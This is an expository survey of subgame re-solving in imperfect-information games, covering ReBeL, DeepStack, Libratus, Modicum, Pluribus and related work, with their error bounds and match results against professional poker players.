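The program follows a random round, not the final average, because CFR-D needs values at the ranges of every round. Theorem 2 of Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues uses this to show that training covers all of them. CFR-D always begins with the same mixtures, so the ranges in round 1 are always the same. The program eventually picks round 1, visits those ranges and learns their values. From then on the ranges in round 2 are also always the same, and the argument continues round by round. The theorem bounds the error in the values by C/√T, where C depends on the game. It assumes a memory that stores the latest value for every belief state it has seen, so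 the result is only a guide for a neural network.

### Why ReBeL also picks a random round during play

During a real game, the program does not know the opponent's strategy or, therefore, the opponent's range. If it assumes the ranges implied by its final average strategies, it may reply with "always paper" in doubled-scissors, which loses to scissors. ReBeL instead runs the training procedure without the random moves. It solves the subgame, picks a round at random, plays that round's strategy, and assumes that the opponent did the same.

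The one-card game shows why this works. In each round of the CFR-D run described earlier, player 2's best reply was either to always call or to always fold, and both strategies are easy to exploit. But player 2 called in about two thirds of the rounds, so a program that picks a round at random and plays its reply calls with probability about 2/3, which is the equilibrium strategy. Knowing the algorithm doesn't help an opponent who doesn't know which round the program picked. The method needs no gadget game and no stored values for the opponent.

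A program that picks early rounds will sometimes play badly, because the first strategies are poor. ReBeL reduces this risk by giving each round a weight proportional to its number. With 1,000 rounds, it picks one of the first 100 about 1% of the time, compared with 10% if all rounds had equal weight.

Theorem 3 gives the resulting error. Suppose the network's values are off by at most δ and the program runs T rounds of CFR in each subgame. The proof works upwards from the end of the game, where the strategy is a k₁/√T-Nash equilibrium for some constant k₁. If play below the depth limit is a δ-Nash equilibrium, the strategy one level up is a (k₂δ + k₃/√T)-Nash equilibrium. Over a fixed number of levels this comes to

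C₁ × δ + C₂/√T

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The printed theorem also multiplies the second term by δ, but this does not follow from the proof, and it would mean that a perfect network gives an exact equilibrium after a single round. Four times as many rounds halve the second term but leave the first unchanged, so beyond a certain point only a better network helps.

### ReBeL's results

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues measured ReBeL's exploitability in a shortened form of no-limit hold'em in which betting starts in the third round. This game has roughly 2 × 10^11 information sets. ReBeL's strategy was about as exploitable as one produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game; strong poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful in this game. Random training did work in Leduc and Goofspiel, but a public state in those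 games contains far fewer private holdings than the 1,326 in hold'em.

In full heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Before an adjustment that removes some of the luck, the margin was 358 ± 188. ReBeL also beat Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, two earlier champions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 9 ± 4 and 45 ± 5. It averaged less than two seconds per hand and never took more than five for a decision. Unlike earlier top programs, it did not group similar hands together, although its designers chose the bet sizes manually.

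The result against Kim is 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that ReBeL was the better player, but Kim is only one person. None of these matches measures exploitability. The experimenters could estimate it in small versions of Liar's dice. In three of them, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.015 to 0.024, depending on the version, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR on the whole game.

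The poker program also departs from the theory. CFR-D's strategies keep changing sharply in late rounds of solving, so the network has to be accurate on a wide variety of inputs. ReBeL's poker version therefore gives the network the ranges of the average strategies so far, which settle down. A version of this idea that is proven to converge did worse than CFR-D when both had exact leaf values. The version in the poker program did better, but Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues could not prove that it converges. With plain CFR-D but otherwise identical training, the program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3.

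### Letting the opponent choose a strategy at the depth limit

The other approach, multi-valued states, uses estimates that do not depend on the ranges and gives the opponent an extra move. When play reaches the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several ready-made strategies for the rest of the game. The program is assumed to continue with its blueprint, and the players receive the average payoff from playing those two strategies against each other. Each position has several values, one for each strategy the opponent can choose.

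In doubled-scissors, player 2's ready-made strategies could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The values of each position are then the payoffs against these three replies, and solving the depth-limited game gives the correct mixture of 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. Player 2 has to make the same choice in all positions they cannot tell apart. If player 2 could choose separately after each of player 1's moves, player 1 would lose with every move and would always play rock, which loses 1 instead of 2.

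The set of strategies must also include ones that punish mistakes. If it leaves out "always scissors", the solution for player 1 is to play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, which seems to earn 0.4 per game. In the real game, player 2 can answer with scissors and win 1.6 per game.

Proposition 1 of Brown, Sandholm and Amos states when the method is exact. Suppose the program's strategy below the depth limit is part of an equilibrium, and the opponent can choose any pure strategy there, meaning one that never randomizes. Then the program's solution of the depth-limited game is part of an equilibrium of the full game. (If the depth-limited game does not begin at the start of the full game, the program also needs the opponent's best-reply values at its root, as in a gadget game.)

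The proof is short when the depth-limited game starts at the beginning of the full game. Let *g* be the amount that the blueprint guarantees against any opponent. If the program also played the blueprint above the limit, it would get at least *g*, because the opponent has the same options as in the full game. The best strategy above the limit therefore guarantees at least *g* too. This guarantee holds in the full game if the program continues with its blueprint below the limit, as the leaf values assume. If the blueprint is an equilibrium strategy, *g* is the value of the game, and no strategy can guarantee more. With a weaker blueprint, the solution is still no more exploitable than the blueprint, as Kovařík and colleagues note.

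They also point out that the theorem cannot be used directly. Finding the lower part of an equilibrium strategy normally requires solving the upper part as well, and there are too many pure strategies to include them all. In practice, the program uses an approximate blueprint and a handful of opponent strategies. Even a few strategies give the opponent many options, because the opponent chooses among them separately at each information set. With ten strategies and 100 information sets at the depth limit, there are 10^100 combinations.

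Brown, Sandholm and Amos generate these strategies in two ways:

- They distort the blueprint, for instance by multiplying every probability of folding by ten and rescaling. A player who folds, calls and raises with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 then does so with probabilities 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, the distorted strategy is still a best reply to it, because all the actions that an equilibrium mixes are equally good.
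- They solve the depth-limited game with only the blueprint as the opponent's option, compute an approximate best reply to the solution, add it to the set and solve again. This resembles the double-oracle method.

They tested the second way in flop hold'em with a bet of three quarters of the pot, which the simplified game used for the blueprint did not contain. With a single value per position, the response was more exploitable than one that treated the bet as half the pot or the full pot. With 16 values, it was almost as good as if the simplified game had included the bet. A subgame that ran to the end of the game would have been about 10,000 times larger.

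### Modicum, a poker program for a laptop

Modicum uses this method to play heads-up no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute. The program plays on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, at an average of 20 seconds per hand. In the first betting round, each position at the depth limit has ten values, which the program reads from a 240 MB table. In the second round, each has four values, one for the blueprint and one for each of three versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. The program estimates these four values by playing out sample hands. From the third round on, it solves to the end of the game.

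Its opponents had used far more computation. Baby Tartanian8 took about 2 million core hours and 18 TB of memory, and Slumbot took 250,000 core hours and 2 TB. Both play from precomputed tables. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
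| One value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Most of the gain over the blueprint comes from searching during play, and the additional values turn narrow losses into narrow wins. The theorem does not cover Modicum as built, because the blueprint is only approximate and Modicum uses unsafe re-solving in the first two betting rounds. When a small neural network replaced the sample hands in the second round, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10.

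Multi-valued states need much less computation than range-based values. Modicum's network has 34 inputs and four outputs, and the program can evaluate each position once before solving, because the values do not depend on the ranges. A range-based network has to run again whenever the ranges change, about 500 times per solve with the best poker algorithms. ReBeL used 90 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its training data, but it needed no blueprint and beat Slumbot by about four times as much as Modicum did. Multi-valued states also need more computation as the number of values per position grows, while a range-based network takes the same time however accurate it is.

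Researchers have since combined features of the two approaches. Kovařík and colleagues show that multi-valued states are equivalent to a value function that is optimal against a limited set of strategies. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) describes an extension in which both players choose a strategy at the depth limit. It also warns that the opponent's strategies may not be best responses to any strategy. Kubíček and colleagues used the two-sided version in their 2026 matches between re-solving methods.

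### When even one public state is too large

A range-based network needs an input for every private holding, which is impractical in games with a lot of hidden information. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Recon Chess, in which the players see little of each other's moves. One answer, described in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), is to solve subgames that contain only some of the positions consistent with public information, and let both players change their strategies everywhere within them.

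The Stratego program Ataraxos doesn't use an equilibrium solver during play. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), it samples possible positions from a network that predicts the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward a limited number of steps, and averages the network's values of the resulting positions. It then adjusts its strategy once towards the better moves.

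*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) keeps the solver but learns a smaller game for it to solve. The program, LAMIR, has no access to the rules while it plays, so it learns from recorded games to predict which information sets, payoffs and legal actions follow from a pair of moves. It also learns to sort each player's information sets in a public state into at most L groups, for example by grouping those with the same legal actions or similar strategies.

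At each decision, LAMIR builds the subgame from these predictions, looks one move ahead and runs 1,000 rounds of CFR+. At the depth limit, it uses multi-valued states for both players. Each player has ten variants of a strategy learned in self-play, so each position there has 100 values, one for each pair of variants. The variants correspond to typical directions in which the strategy changed during training. Kubíček and Lisý chose this design because a range-based function would have required a second phase of training.

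Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability in five-card Goofspiel and a small Oshi-Zumo, comparing LAMIR with Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method that does not search. With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD after the same 100,000 training games. In Oshi-Zumo, five groups were enough to represent the game perfectly, although the largest public state has 625 information sets. In Goofspiel, 30 groups gave every information set its own group, but some exploitability remained. They attribute most of it to errors in the learned model's predicted payoffs. This fits another of their tests, in which the learned grouping on the real game tree matched the game's structure.

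In larger Goofspiel games, where some decisions have more than 10^18 possible positions, only win rates are available. LAMIR won 54%, 61% and 80% of its games against RNaD with 10, 13 and 15 cards when it grouped information sets by legal actions. When it grouped them by strategy, it won 62%, 58% and 62%. An earlier program by Kubíček and others, which searches only when the subgame is small enough, won 52% with 13 cards.

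The subgames still grow quickly. With 20 groups per player, 15 cards and ten variants each, a one-move search can have 20² × 15² × 10², or 9 million, endpoints. The model also does not represent chance events, so Kubíček and Lisý had to use the real rules for dealing cards in Leduc hold'em.

Grouping can also make a player forget something they knew earlier, and CFR's guarantee assumes that players forget nothing. The guarantee still holds for some games where grouping makes players forget, including Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, but not for Battleships, dark chess or Stratego.

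## How does error grow when a program re-solves at every turn?

Re-solving a subgame requires a blueprint, or at least a list of the values the opponent could get against one. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so any blueprint that fits into memory must simplify the game heavily. DeepStack, a program that played against professionals in late 2016, does not use a blueprint. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues call its method continual re-solving (*DeepStack*, 2017). At each turn, the program re-solves the game from the current public state, plays one move from the solution and deletes the rest. Each solve starts from numbers that the previous one produced, so errors can build up over a hand.

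### What DeepStack stores between turns

DeepStack keeps two lists. One is its own range. The other gives a counterfactual value for every hand the opponent might hold, which limits what the opponent should be able to get with that hand. At the start of the game every hand in the range is equally likely, and a first solve from the start of the game supplies the opponent's values. The lists then change as follows:

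| Event | DeepStack's range | Opponent's values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | multiply each hand's probability by the probability of that action with that hand, then rescale | take the values for that action from the latest solution |
| a public card appears | set every hand that contains the card to zero | take the values for that card from the latest solution |
| the opponent acts | no change | no change |

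Suppose a particular pair of aces and a particular seven-two are equally likely in DeepStack's range, and its latest solution is to raise 90% of the time with the aces and 10% of the time with the seven-two. If DeepStack raises, the aces become nine times as likely as the seven-two. If one of those aces then appears on the table, that pair drops out of the range.

The last row is surprising because DeepStack keeps the same values after the opponent bets. These are the values, from before the bet, of the opponent's best action with each hand. Suppose that with some hand checking is worth 3 to the opponent and betting is worth 2. If the opponent bets, the stored value remains 3. The new strategy may let the bet earn up to 3, but the opponent still has no reason to prefer it to checking. This is the same kind of gift as in the earlier coin game. If betting was the best action, the stored value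 is already correct.

DeepStack therefore doesn't need the opponent's range, and it doesn't have to match the bet to one it has seen before. The gadget game rebuilds a suitable range by letting the opponent choose which hands to bring into the subgame. This takes many rounds of solving, so for its first action in a betting round DeepStack starts from an estimate of the range. If it acts second, it deals the opponent hands from a mixture of 90% the estimate and 10% a uniform distribution, which keeps the guarantee. If it acts first, it makes the opponent enter with a hand from the estimate 90% of the time, which is faster but loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

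### Looking ahead to the end of the round

In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack solves to the end of the round and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond it. From the third round on, it solves to the end of the game, although in the third round it groups similar hands together for the betting after the last card.

DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. The depth limit alone reduces the game at the start of a hand to at most 10^17 decision points, and the short list of actions brings this down to about 10^7. DeepStack runs 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant in each of the first three betting rounds and 2,000 in the last, and leaves the early iterations out of the average strategy. On a single graphics card it took three seconds per action on average, while its human opponents, some of whom were playing several games at once,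 took 15.

### Training the value networks

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. They first generated ten million random situations just after the fourth public card, each with its own pot, public cards and ranges. To make a range, they sorted the hands by strength, divided them into a weaker and a stronger half, and split the probability randomly between the two. They repeated this within each half until they reached single hands. This produces many ranges in which strong or weak hands dominate, which may explain why training on random situations worked for DeepStack, even though ReBeL's network learned nothing useful from it in a shortened hold'em game.

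They solved each situation with 1,000 rounds of CFR+, which took more than 175 years of processor time in total on a cluster with 6,144 cores. They then solved a million situations just after the third public card, using the network trained on the first solutions to estimate values beyond the depth limit, and trained a second network on the results. A third network estimates the second network's average output over all 22,100 possible sets of the first three public cards, which speeds up play before these cards appear.

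The two main networks have seven layers of 500 units. They take the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, with the hands sorted into 1,000 groups, and return a value for every hand. A final step makes the two players' average values sum to zero. For example, if the network's values have one player winning 0.30 of the pot on average and the other losing 0.26, the sum is 0.04, so the step subtracts 0.02 from every value and the averages become 0.28 and −0.28.

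On situations outside the training data, the average error measure was 0.026 of the pot for the first network and 0.034 for the second. The first network helped produce the answers that the second was tested on, so the second figure leaves out any error the first network introduced into them. However, a situation may have several correct sets of values, so part of the measured error may only be a difference between two valid answers.

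### Adding up the errors

The bound for re-solving one subgame limits how many chips the re-solve can add to exploitability, however exploitable the strategy was before. After the first re-solve, the old strategy with its re-solved part can serve as the blueprint for the second, and the same bound applies again. The total increase is therefore at most the sum of the bounds for each re-solve. In the Leduc example, one re-solve added at most 0.007, so four in a row add at most 0.028.

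The supplement to the DeepStack paper turns this into a proof for the whole game. Each re-solve adds two kinds of error.

- The stored values may be wrong. If a value is too high, the opponent may gain the difference. If it is too low, even the old strategy could not hold the opponent to it, and the solver has to give way somewhere. Together these cost at most ε, the total error of the values over all the opponent's hands.
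- The new solution is only approximate. As in CFR-D, its error is at most k/√T + jε, where T is the number of rounds.

Since j is at least 1, a re-solve adds at most k/√T + 2jε. The first solve of the game contributes k/√T + jε. After d re-solves, the exploitability of DeepStack's strategy is therefore at most

(d + 1) × k/√T + (2d + 1) × jε

The factors are 5 and 9 with four re-solves, and 9 and 17 with eight. To keep the first term the same size when going from four re-solves to eight, the program needs (9/5)² = 3.24 times as many rounds in each solve. The solves run one after another, so the work also grows in proportion to their number. In CFR-D with several levels, each level multiplies the work.

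Here k is the payoff spread Δ, times the number of information sets in the part of the game being solved, times the square root of the number of actions, and j is the number of subgames below the depth limit. For each, the theorem uses the largest value from any solve in the hand. These constants make the bound too loose to predict the actual error. With stacks of 200 big blinds, Δ is 400. Even if DeepStack's first solve covered a single decision with 1,326 possible hands and five actions, k/√T would be about 37,500 big blinds after 1,000 rounds, although nobody can lose more than 200 in a hand. The theorem is still informative about how the error changes with T, ε and d.

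The program that played the matches also differs from the one in the theorem. Moravčík and colleagues point out that leaving out most bet sizes voids the guarantee. The theorem also needs the values that the opponent's best reply would earn, but DeepStack stores the average values from its own solving. In small games, using these averages usually produced less exploitable strategies. Moravčík and colleagues suggest this is because each imperfect solve lets the best reply earn a little more, so the best-reply values rise from turn to turn, and the slightly lower averages offset the rise.

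### The later bound and shrinking subgames

Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the method from poker to two-player zero-sum games in general. Their program, MCCR, needs no value network. It solves every subgame with a version of CFR that follows one random line of play per round, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Suppose MCCR runs T₀ rounds before the game and T rounds in each of N re-solves. Its exploitability is then at most

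C × (2/√T₀ + (2N − 1)/√T)

The errors again add up. Each solve contributes its own error and, unless it is the last, the error in the values it passes to the next solve. The proof shows that the same bound applies to each error, so the initial solve and every re-solve except the last count twice. The factor C grows with the number of the player's information sets, with the payoff spread, and as the least likely line of play becomes rarer in the samples.

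This bound treats every subgame as if it were as large as the first, but subgames usually shrink quickly as the game goes on. Šustr and colleagues remark that a more careful calculation would replace N by a small constant. For example, if the error limit halves with each re-solve, ten re-solves contribute less than 4 times the first limit, instead of 19 times.

The saving depends on how much the players see. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. The only public information is the number of moves so far, so there is one public state for each stage, and a re-solve has to cover everything that could still happen from there. Since most of a game's information sets lie near its end, these subgames shrink very little at first.

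In the tests, MCCR depended heavily on how well it estimated the values it passed on. The estimates settled early in Liar's dice and a small poker game but slowly in larger Goofspiel and phantom tic-tac-toe. Exploitability fell as thinking time increased in the games where the experimenters could measure it. In Liar's dice, MCCR was less exploitable than the same sampling method without re-solving, but in Goofspiel it was more exploitable.

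MCCR also lost to information-set Monte Carlo tree search, which is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, in every game except small Liar's dice. Šustr and colleagues note that these losses do not mean MCCR is the more exploitable of the two. But an equilibrium player cannot lose on average when the programs take turns in each seat, as they did here. So with at most a second per move, MCCR was still some way from equilibrium in the games it lost.

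### When is an online player sound?

Exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy, but a program that computes its moves during play may not have one. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a variant of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public random event then puts player 2 in situation A or situation B, with equal probability, and player 2 chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 is safe as long as their probabilities of choosing heads in A and B average one half.

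Now let player 2 be a program that plays heads in whichever situation it meets first, plays tails in the other, and repeats these choices forever. Asking for its move in A and then in B gives heads in A and tails in B, which is an equilibrium strategy. Asking in the other order gives tails in A and heads in B, which is also an equilibrium strategy. But the program always plays heads in the first match, so an opponent who knows this wins.

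Šustr and colleagues therefore judge a program over repeated matches against an opponent who may remember earlier ones. A program is (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of k or more matches, its expected average payoff against every opponent is at least what a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy would get. It is ε-sound if this holds from the first match. Checking this condition directly is usually impossible, so they also define three ways a program's moves can agree with an equilibrium.

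| Kind of consistency | What it requires | What it guarantees with hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Local | each single decision belongs to some ε-equilibrium | nothing |
| Global | all decisions in a series of matches together belong to one ε-equilibrium | over k matches, an average shortfall of at most ε plus a term that falls as 1/k |
| Strong global | one ε-equilibrium, fixed in advance, covers every possible series | ε-soundness |

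The program in the example is globally consistent, and it loses 1 in the first match and nothing on average afterwards. Local consistency is a much weaker condition. One equilibrium strategy for player 2 is heads in A and tails in B, and another is an even mixture in both. A program that follows the first in A and the second in B plays heads three quarters of the time overall, and player 1 can win 0.5 per match by always choosing heads. In games without hidden information, local consistency is enough if the decisions come from a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

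Online Outcome Sampling has this problem, although its designers had presented it as guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. Before each move, it runs a sampled CFR on the whole game, with extra samples for the current situation. Runs for different situations can approach different equilibria. In the matching-pennies variant, Šustr and colleagues found that each run gave a strategy with exploitability of about 0.001, while the strategy pieced together from them still had 0.17 after a million rounds. They had chosen starting regrets that made the runs likely to approach different equilibria, so the test proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. They report a similar result for a very small poker game.

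Continual re-solving avoids the problem because the stored range and values tie each solve to the one before. If the computation is deterministic and carries nothing over from earlier hands, it gives the same answer whenever the same situation comes up, so the program in effect follows a single strategy that nobody has written down. Šustr and colleagues count DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL as strongly globally consistent. The bounds above can then apply to the strategy the program plays.

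### Libratus and unforeseen bets

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, plays the first two betting rounds from a blueprint, the solution of a simplified game. When the third round begins, it re-solves the rest of the game in finer detail, and again after every later bet by the opponent. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) also describe a third module, which extends the blueprint over time. Libratus re-solves fewer times per hand than DeepStack. It also solves its subgames to the end of the hand, which avoids the errors of a value network, but the weaknesses of its blueprint remain in the early rounds.

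A blueprint contains only a few bet sizes, and opponents can choose others. Programs usually treated a bet outside the blueprint as the nearest one in it. Suppose the pot is 100 and the blueprint contains bets of 50 and 100. To make a bluff of size b earn nothing on average, a player should call with probability 100/(100 + b), which is 2/3 for a bet of 50, 4/7 for 75 and 1/2 for 100. A program that treats 75 as 100 calls half the time, so every bluff of 75 earns 12.5 on average. Rounding down at random three times in seven fixes this case by raising the calling rate to 4/7. But the program then plays the rest of the hand as if the pot were a different size.

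Nested solving computes a reply to the actual bet. Brown and Sandholm describe two versions. The one that needs less computation starts the subgame just after the unfamiliar bet. It sets the opponent's stopping values by estimating what each hand could have earned from the actions in the blueprint. If these include a nearly optimal action, the estimates are close to the right values. The program then adds the solution to its blueprint and repeats the procedure at the next unfamiliar bet. The other version starts just before the bet, so it must also recompute the replies to every other action. After an unfamiliar first action, that means solving the whole game again.

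To compare these methods with rounding, Brown and Sandholm returned to flop hold'em. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The other player's strategy came from a game without the 0.75 bet, so this player had to round that bet or re-solve whenever the opponent made it. The table gives this player's exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Reply to the unfamiliar bet | Exploitability |
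|---|---|
| Rounding at random to a known size | 1,465 |
| Re-solving gadget | 150.2 |
| Max-margin with gifts, expensive version | 149.2 |
| Unsafe re-solving, expensive version | 148.3 |
| Max-margin | 122.0 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 119.1 |

Even the worst re-solving method cut exploitability to about a tenth. The methods differed little by comparison, and unsafe re-solving did no worse here than two of the safe ones. The test covers only one missing bet size in one game, but it measures exploitability exactly, which is impossible in the full game.

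### The matches against professionals

DeepStack's match ran from 7 November to 12 December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, and the three best finishers received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed all 3,000 hands, and the 33 players together played 44,852.

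DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable. Because luck with the cards affects results so much, the experimenters also used an adjustment that subtracts estimated luck without biasing the average, and got 486 ± 40. Reaching that precision without the adjustment would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

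DeepStack's adjusted margin against the eleven players who finished was 394, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them individually. The exception was the best finisher, who won chips from DeepStack. After the adjustment, DeepStack was ahead by 70 ± 119, so that match does not settle which of the two was better.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four top specialists, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did against it. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Brown and Sandholm give the statistical significance as 99.98%. In 2015 an earlier program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

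The opponents were too different for the two margins to show which program was stronger. DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professional poker players, and most never finished. Libratus's smaller margin is the more impressive result, because its opponents were specialists in this form of poker who had much more money at stake and far more hands in which to look for its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm accordingly describe their match as the first in which a program defeated top humans at no-limit poker, although DeepStack's match was earlier.

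Because a match does not measure exploitability, Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with local best response, a program that knows its opponent's exact probabilities. At each decision it picks the action that would earn most if nobody bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. It won 4,675, 4,020 and 3,302 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1, all of which play from solutions of simplified games. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Local best response lost between 383 and 775 to DeepStack, depending on its settings.

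The test is strong evidence against the three older programs but weaker evidence for DeepStack. An opponent that plans several bets ahead might still find weaknesses, for example in the value networks. DeepStack's own developers ran the test, and two of them had invented it.

ReBeL later dropped this design's random training situations and stored opponent values, and in 2026 Kubíček and colleagues refined the gadget.

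## Does the method work beyond two-player poker?

Programs have beaten top humans at six-player poker and at chess with hidden pieces, although each game lacks a feature that the heads-up poker programs described so far rely on. In heads-up poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses, and a public state contains at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands, which a program can hold in memory. With six players, the usual safety proof fails. In chess with hidden pieces, the public states are far too large to list.

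### Poker with six players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player a certain result, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses the Lemonade Stand Game to show that players who each choose a strategy from a different equilibrium may not be in equilibrium together. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, so three players might stand at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and turning all three by the same angle gives another equilibrium. Suppose player 1 takes 0 degrees from this equilibrium, player 2 takes 180 from the equilibrium at 60, 180 and 300, and player 3 takes 340 from the one at 100, 220 and 340. Players 1 and 3 end up 20 degrees apart, and player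 3 would do better to move.

Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans rather than compute an equilibrium. Their program, Pluribus, uses much the same techniques as their two-player programs. Its blueprint comes from a sampled version of CFR, which need not converge to an equilibrium with more than two players. From the second betting round on, Pluribus re-solves up to a depth limit. At that limit, every player still in the hand chooses among the blueprint and three biased versions of it, a choice that Modicum gave only to the opponent. Pluribus starts each subgame from the ranges that its own computed strategies imply for everyone at the table, so its re-solving is unsafe.

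Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors. It played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

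Both margins are about two standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player in these matches. Pluribus also kept the same alias for 12 days, so the professionals could study its play, and its win rate stayed fairly steady. But the matches don't measure how much a player who knew its strategy could win against it.

### Why the safety proof needs two opposed players

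The proof for two players shows that re-solving does not let the opponent earn more than before. This also limits how much the program can lose, because the opponent's gain is the program's loss. With three players, one opponent may gain from another's loss, so limiting one opponent's earnings does not necessarily limit the program's losses.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, measure a set of strategies by the largest gain that any single player could get by deviating. They call an update harmful if it raises this figure by more than a small tolerance. Their example has three players, but player 3 has no move:

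| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| keep | stay or leave | 0, 0, 0 |
| shift | stay | 0, −1, 1 |
| shift | leave | −1, 0, 1 |

In the blueprint, player 1 keeps and player 2 stays, and nobody can gain by deviating. If player 1 re-solves, the solver may return "shift" instead, because it also earns 0 when player 2 stays. But if player 1 shifts, player 2 loses 1 to player 3 and could gain 1 by leaving.

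Player 2 can still earn at most 0 against the new strategy, but player 3 now gets 1 instead of 0. Checking only player 2's value therefore misses the problem. A program meant to protect every player must add up the gains of all its opponents.

### A bound with four terms

Li and Huang prove that re-solving by one player raises the largest gain from deviating by at most the sum of four quantities:

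- **Unrealized value:** how much more the re-solving player could earn against the blueprint opponents by changing only their own moves in the subgame.
- **Solving error:** the part of that amount which the new strategy still fails to earn.
- **Opponents' gains inside the subgame:** for each opponent, how far their best reply there exceeds their blueprint value, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players lead to each root information set.
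- **Change in total payoff:** a limit on how much the update can change the sum of all players' payoffs.

In the example above, the four terms are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the bound is exact.

The proof is easiest when the total payoff is constant. An opponent's possible gain is the value of their best reply minus their current payoff. The update raises the value of the best reply by at most that opponent's own term in the list, and it lowers their current payoff by the other players' combined gain. The re-solving player gained the unrealized value minus the solving error, and each of the other opponents gained at most their own term. The re-solving player's possible gain rises by at most the solving error, because the opponents' strategies have not changed. If the total payoff can vary, the fourth term covers the difference.

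The players' payoffs in poker add up to a constant unless the house takes a share of each pot. With a 10% share in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which each player holds one card, the fourth term was at most 8.4% of the largest payoff. The change in total payoff that Li and Huang measured was much smaller.

The unrealized value matters even with two players. Suppose player 2 can take 1 from player 1 immediately or let player 1 choose between winning 0 and winning 1. In the blueprint, player 2 lets player 1 choose, and player 1 takes 0. Each of them could gain 1 by deviating. If re-solving makes player 1 take the 1, player 2 could gain 2 by ending the game at the start, so the largest gain rises from 1 to 2. Player 1's strategy is no easier to beat, though, since the most player 2 can win against it is still 1. The largest gain also counts mistakes in the opponents' blueprint, so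 using the bound can mean rejecting an update that does player 1 no harm. The sum of the players' gains stays at 2. For this sum, Li and Huang's bound depends only on the opponents' gains inside the subgame and the change in total payoff.

### Testing the bound

Li and Huang use the bound as a certificate. After re-solving, the program computes one best reply for each opponent inside the subgame. If the bound on the increase is above 0.02 antes, the program discards the new strategy and keeps the blueprint. Li and Huang tested the certificate on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker with blueprints of varying quality, using 56 updates per method in Kuhn and 540 in Leduc.

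| Method | Harmful in Kuhn | Accepted in Kuhn | Harmful in Leduc | Accepted in Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard gadget | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Gadget using all players' ranges | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The certificate accepted no harmful updates, but it also rejected some harmless ones. With the standard gadget in Kuhn, 71% of the updates were harmless and the certificate accepted 41%. In Leduc, 98% were harmless and it accepted 86%.

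The standard gadget does worse with three players partly because it weights the root positions by the moves of chance and the program alone. These weights are right for evaluating the opponent in a two-player game, but with three players the right weights for one opponent also depend on how the other has played, and no single set is right for both. In one game that Li and Huang constructed, the gadget calculated that opponents had gained 0.46 and 0.74 at some information sets, although the program had not changed its strategy.

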